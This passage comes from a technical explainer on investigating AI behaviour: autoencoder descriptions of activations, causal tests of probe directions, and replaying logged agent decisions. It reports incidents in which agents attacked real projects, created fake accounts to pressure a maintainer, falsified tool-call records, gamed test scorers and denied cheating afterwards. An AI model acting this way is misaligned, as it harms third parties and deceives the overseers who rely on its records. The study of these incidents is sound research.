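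One reason to distrust these descriptions is that, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes, nothing in the training goal requires them to be faithful. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation but be wrong about what the activation does. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the autoencoder was given a text on Korean history and named a historical source that the text never mentioned. This false claim could still help the reconstructor by pointing to Korean history.

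In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The test compared the autoencoder's description with an alternative by checking which one the reconstructor turned into a vector closer to the original activation. The autoencoder's description came closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original came closer only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%. The test covered one autoencoder and assumed that its original descriptions were true. But the false claims were about the conversation itself, which should be easier to judge than claims about the model's plans.

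Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more reliable. Removing a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Better training may make the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalized false ones briefly at the end of training, which made checkable claims much more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead trained the reconstructor to model the range of activations that could fit a description, which slowed the growth of invented claims.

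Neither change solves the harder problem of explaining why the model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3-8B with the black-square hint, which marked the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the 31st. When the model got that question wrong, they checked whether removing the misleading square changed its answer. A judge then had to predict the result from the autoencoder's description. The judge's predictions improved only early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

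One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, even a perfect description of the activation wouldn't show how the model reached its answer. For now, generated text is useful for finding hypotheses, particularly when the same theme appears at many tokens. It is poor evidence about causes until somebody has tested the hypothesis separately.

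### Testing whether the model uses a direction

Suppose the flight recommendations in the earlier example come from a travel assistant that the operator runs on an open-weight model. A remark about how an airline treats its staff makes the assistant recommend that airline less often, and a probe detects such remarks almost perfectly from the activations at one layer. The operator wants to know whether v, the direction the probe reads, affects the recommendations. The numbers below are invented.

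1. Make a prediction. If the model uses v, removing it should bring recommendations of the criticized airline back toward their level without the remark.
2. Choose new requests. The operator writes 200 that played no part in training the probe, each in a version with the remark and one without.
3. Remove the direction. If v has a length of 1, the changed activation is h′ = h − (v · h)v.
4. Run the same requests with random changes of equal size, to find out how much any disturbance would affect the answer.
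5. Check for damage. The assistant should still write clearly, and its answers to requests without the remark should hardly change.

The random changes can easily be too small. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers and a length of 100, and its component along v is 8. Removing v changes the activation by 8, but removing a random direction typically changes it by only about 100 / √4,096, or 1.6. The operator should instead add a random vector with a length of 8.

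| Condition | Criticized airline recommended (of 200) |
|---|---|
| No remark | 120 |
| Remark, activations unchanged | 60 |
| Remark, v removed | 104 |
| Remark, random change of equal size (average of 20) | 62 |

The remark reduced the airline's recommendations by 60. Removing v restored 44 of them, while random changes restored 2, so v seems to account for about 70% of the remark's effect. If removing v had restored only 2 or 3, the probe would still detect the remark well, but the operator would have no evidence that the model used v.

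A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information, because another copy may exist at a different layer or token. In the couplet experiment, replacing the whole activation at one token didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same method worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The travel test also doesn't establish what the direction v represents. It might be poor treatment of staff, criticism of the airline, or negative comments in general. The operator could repeat the test with complaints about delays and about the weather. If removing v also cancels the effect of complaints about delays, "criticism of the airline" is a better label. Replacing a concept can test a label more precisely than removing it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" produced the answer 6, which would be unlikely if the directions represented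 only small animals in general.

### From decodable to causal

Evidence from activations can be ranked by what an investigator has tested.

| Level | Test | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A tool recovers the information from examples with known answers | The activation contains the information |
| Predictive on new data | With its settings fixed in advance, the tool predicts behavior on new prompts better than reading the text does | The tool is useful as an alarm or for choosing cases to investigate |
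| Causal | Changing the activation changes the output as predicted, and more than random changes of equal size do | The model uses the information on prompts like those tested |

The label needs a separate check at every level. The "invasive species" feature in *Quote* is not firmly established as a tampering detector even at the first level, because nobody has distinguished its response to inserted tokens from its response to bad grammar.

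The level of evidence needed depends on the decision. A probe that stops harmful requests has to work on new data, but it doesn't have to read anything the model uses. An operator who wants to claim that a user's remark caused a recommendation needs causal evidence, and an average result may not settle a particular case. Even on Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens swaps failed to produce the predicted answer in 30% of trials.

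## Reconstructing from logs why a model acted

Changing activations requires control of the serving engine. An investigator who has only a proxy's log can run a similar test by resending a logged request with one change and counting how often the model acts the same way.

Suppose a company's customer service agent refunds $900, although its instructions require a manager's approval for anything above $500. Its written reasoning includes the sentence "The manager has already approved this." The company wants to know why the agent issued the refund. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

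### From the log to a list of explanations

The investigator can work through six steps:

1. Fix the sequence of events, using the proxy's timestamps and the records of any system the agent acted on.
2. Separate recorded facts from the model's own account.
3. List rival explanations and what each one predicts.
4. Replay the logged context from just before the decision, many times, without changing it.
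5. Change one element and replay the new version equally often.
6. Compare how often the model acts the same way in each version.

The first step is to find all the relevant logs, which is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search found three incidents, but it relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

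For the second step, it helps to write down what each entry establishes.

| Entry in the log | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The system prompt contains the $500 rule | The model received the rule |
| No message or tool result records a manager's approval | The model had no evidence of an approval |
| The model called the refund tool for $900 | The model requested the refund |
| The payment system shows a transfer | The refund happened |
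| The reasoning says that the manager approved | The model wrote this before the call |

The last entry isn't evidence that anybody approved the refund, and it doesn't establish that the model issued the refund because it believed somebody had. UK AISI's open-source tool Transect helps people check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript.

At least four explanations fit this log. The request ended with "close this ticket by 5 p.m.", and the deadline may have led the model to skip the approval. A note in the customer's file says "approved for loyalty program", which the model may have misread as approval for the refund. The customer's email may contain an instruction aimed at the agent. Or the model may often ignore the $500 rule, whatever else the request contains. Removing the deadline, the note or the email should make unapproved refunds less common if that item was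 the cause, but should have little effect if the model often ignores the rule anyway.

### What a replay has to match

A replay is useful only if the model faces the same decision as before. Several things have to match:

- The model version. A provider may have updated the model behind a name, or retired it.
- The full context and settings, including the system prompt, tool definitions and reasoning effort. Agents on long tasks often replace old messages with a summary, and the investigator then needs the summary that the model received.
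- The hidden reasoning. If the provider discards a closed model's encrypted reasoning after an edit, the edited replays lose it while the unedited ones keep it, so the two versions differ in two ways. Removing the reasoning from both makes the comparison fair, but neither version is then quite like the original.
- The tools. A replay must not issue real refunds, so the investigator needs simulated tools that return realistic results. A model that notices the simulation may behave differently.

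Where the replay starts also matters. If it starts after the model has written that the manager approved, nearly every run might end in a refund. That would show only that the model acts on what it has written, not why it wrote that the manager approved.

### Comparing the rates

A single replay proves little because a model's actions vary between runs. Suppose the agent issues the refund in 30% of runs with the deadline and 7.5% without it. If the investigator runs each version once, there is a 28% chance of seeing a refund with the deadline and none without it. But if the deadline made no difference and the rate was 30% either way, the chance of the same results would be 21%.

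Now suppose the investigator runs each version 40 times. The agent issues the refund in 12 runs with the deadline and 3 without it. An approximate 95% range for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 30% and 7.5%, and n₁ and n₂ are both 40. The difference is 22.5 percentage points, give or take 16, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 6 to 39 points. In a shuffling test like the one for comparing two models' answers, about 2% of shuffles produce a gap this large. The deadline probably matters, but 40 runs of each version are too few to tell how much. With 400 runs of each and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 5 points.

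The investigator should either choose the number of runs in advance or stop once the estimate is precise enough, as UK AISI's tool optstop does. Testing many edits makes a false positive more likely. If ten edits have no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass a test with a 5% false positive rate, so any edit that seems to work needs a second round of runs.

A result of 12 refunds against 11 wouldn't prove that the deadline was irrelevant, because it would be consistent with anything from a 22-point drop to a 17-point rise in the refund rate when the deadline was removed.

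Even a clear difference describes how the model handles the request in general, not why it acted as it did in the original run. If removing the deadline never causes a refund, about three-quarters of the refunds (22.5 out of 30) depended on the deadline, but the replays can't show whether the original $900 refund was one of them.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project

UK AISI used edited replays after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute's incident report says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst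 case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The investigators had the transcripts, including the raw reasoning, and could still run the model. The reasoning suggested that Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote that it was probably "actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", but still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute did not yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

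If a factual mistake caused the attack, correcting the mistake should have made attacks rarer. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how the institute tested this. The institute gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Repeatedly editing the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate.

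The institute attributes this to "motivated reasoning", meaning the model favored arguments that let it carry on. One piece of evidence is that Mythos 5 gave bad arguments that its targets were simulated but never bad arguments that they were real, whereas careless errors would probably have gone in both directions. In the technical report on these experiments, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

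These results make an innocent mistake less likely, but they don't show what the model believed. The attack rate may have stayed the same after the edit because the model disregards harm to real people, or because it didn't believe the note. A model that didn't believe the note would have been right, since the replays ran in a simulation. But Järviniemi and colleagues object that the model's reasons for concluding this were invalid, and similar reasoning had led it to attack a real project in July. The model's answer to the direct question shows that it could recognize the harm, but the question may have made it consider harm that it ignored in the other runs.

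Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack. However, the other models may also have been continuing Mythos 5's transcript, and models sometimes behave differently after text they didn't write.

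According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Replays that varied only the signs of a test could help separate these explanations. AISI also cautions that written reasoning alone can't establish why the model acted as it did, and that finding out would take further experiments and information about its training.

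### Inferring motives without the model

In another July incident, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board to cooperate during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They could not replay the main model, an internal one that ran about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had since deactivated it.

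The records were extensive. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. But the records had problems that affect even the first step of an investigation:

- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked the method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
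- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To estimate how much, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.
- At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so that one command appeared in the record while another ran. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

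The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the test's automatic scorer wouldn't read it. In this case, the written reasoning may have been more authentic than parts of the record of actions, but it still doesn't prove why the agents acted as they did.

To study motives, the investigators had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The labelers could assign several motives to one agent.

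| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or gaining access to the scorer | 97 |
| Finding task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, or almost four reasons per agent, so they don't show which reason led an agent to join. An agent might have joined for the scorer alone and mentioned the others in passing. The agents also came from a single hour, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

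Other evidence fits the stated motive of understanding the scorer better than it fits a search for answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They had also spent days on other attempts to fool it. With access to the model, the investigators could have tested this explanation by telling some agents that nobody would check how they got their answers. If the motive was to understand the scorer, those agents should have joined the attack less often.

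Another possible explanation, raised by one researcher, is that the agents treated messages from other agents as instructions because they had learned in training to collaborate in some situations. The investigation's agreed scope did not include how the behavior arose in training.

The investigators also used AI for the analysis, because nobody could have read so much text in the time available. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings, says agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This conclusion is less certain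 because the full report says its AI analysts may have made the agents look more innocent than they were. A second analysis by another company's model would be a useful check.

### Asking the model afterwards

Investigators can also ask a model what it did and why. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) tested how well this works. The institute used a language model to search cybersecurity tests for cheating, which it defined as breaking the rules or going outside the task's scope to reach a goal. It refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor can miss cases, the results are minimum estimates. Every model in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to.

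When the institute asked about these attempts, the models did not consistently admit them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called it allowed. That answer could be dishonest, but the institute notes that the model may have misunderstood the rules. An investigator could test this by asking the same model, in a fresh conversation, whether the rules permit the action. If it answers no there but called its own action allowed, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation.

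The models' written reasoning often didn't explain the cheating because it didn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.7 decides for itself how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. That is much stronger evidence than no mention of cheating, because it shows that the model considered the question before it acted.

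A model's later explanation of an action is weaker evidence than the reasoning it wrote at the time. When somebody asks the refund agent why it acted, it writes new text based on the conversation it receives. Models may have some access to their earlier internal states, as the research on prefills suggests, but recognizing their own text is easier than identifying what caused an action. An investigator can give the transcript to a different model and ask it why the agent acted. If both models cite the deadline, the agent's answer may be only a plausible reading of the transcript.

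Admissions and denials also deserve different weight. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent knowingly broke a rule, and that agents admit this 40% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false. An admission raises the chance to 89%, but a denial lowers it only to 39%. The real rates depend on the model and on how the investigator words the question. A leading question can produce a false confession.

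An explanation can still suggest what to test. If the refund agent says it was hurrying to meet the deadline, the investigator can run the replays without the deadline. A fall from 12 refunds to 3 would support the agent's explanation, but that evidence would be just as strong if nobody had asked the agent for one.
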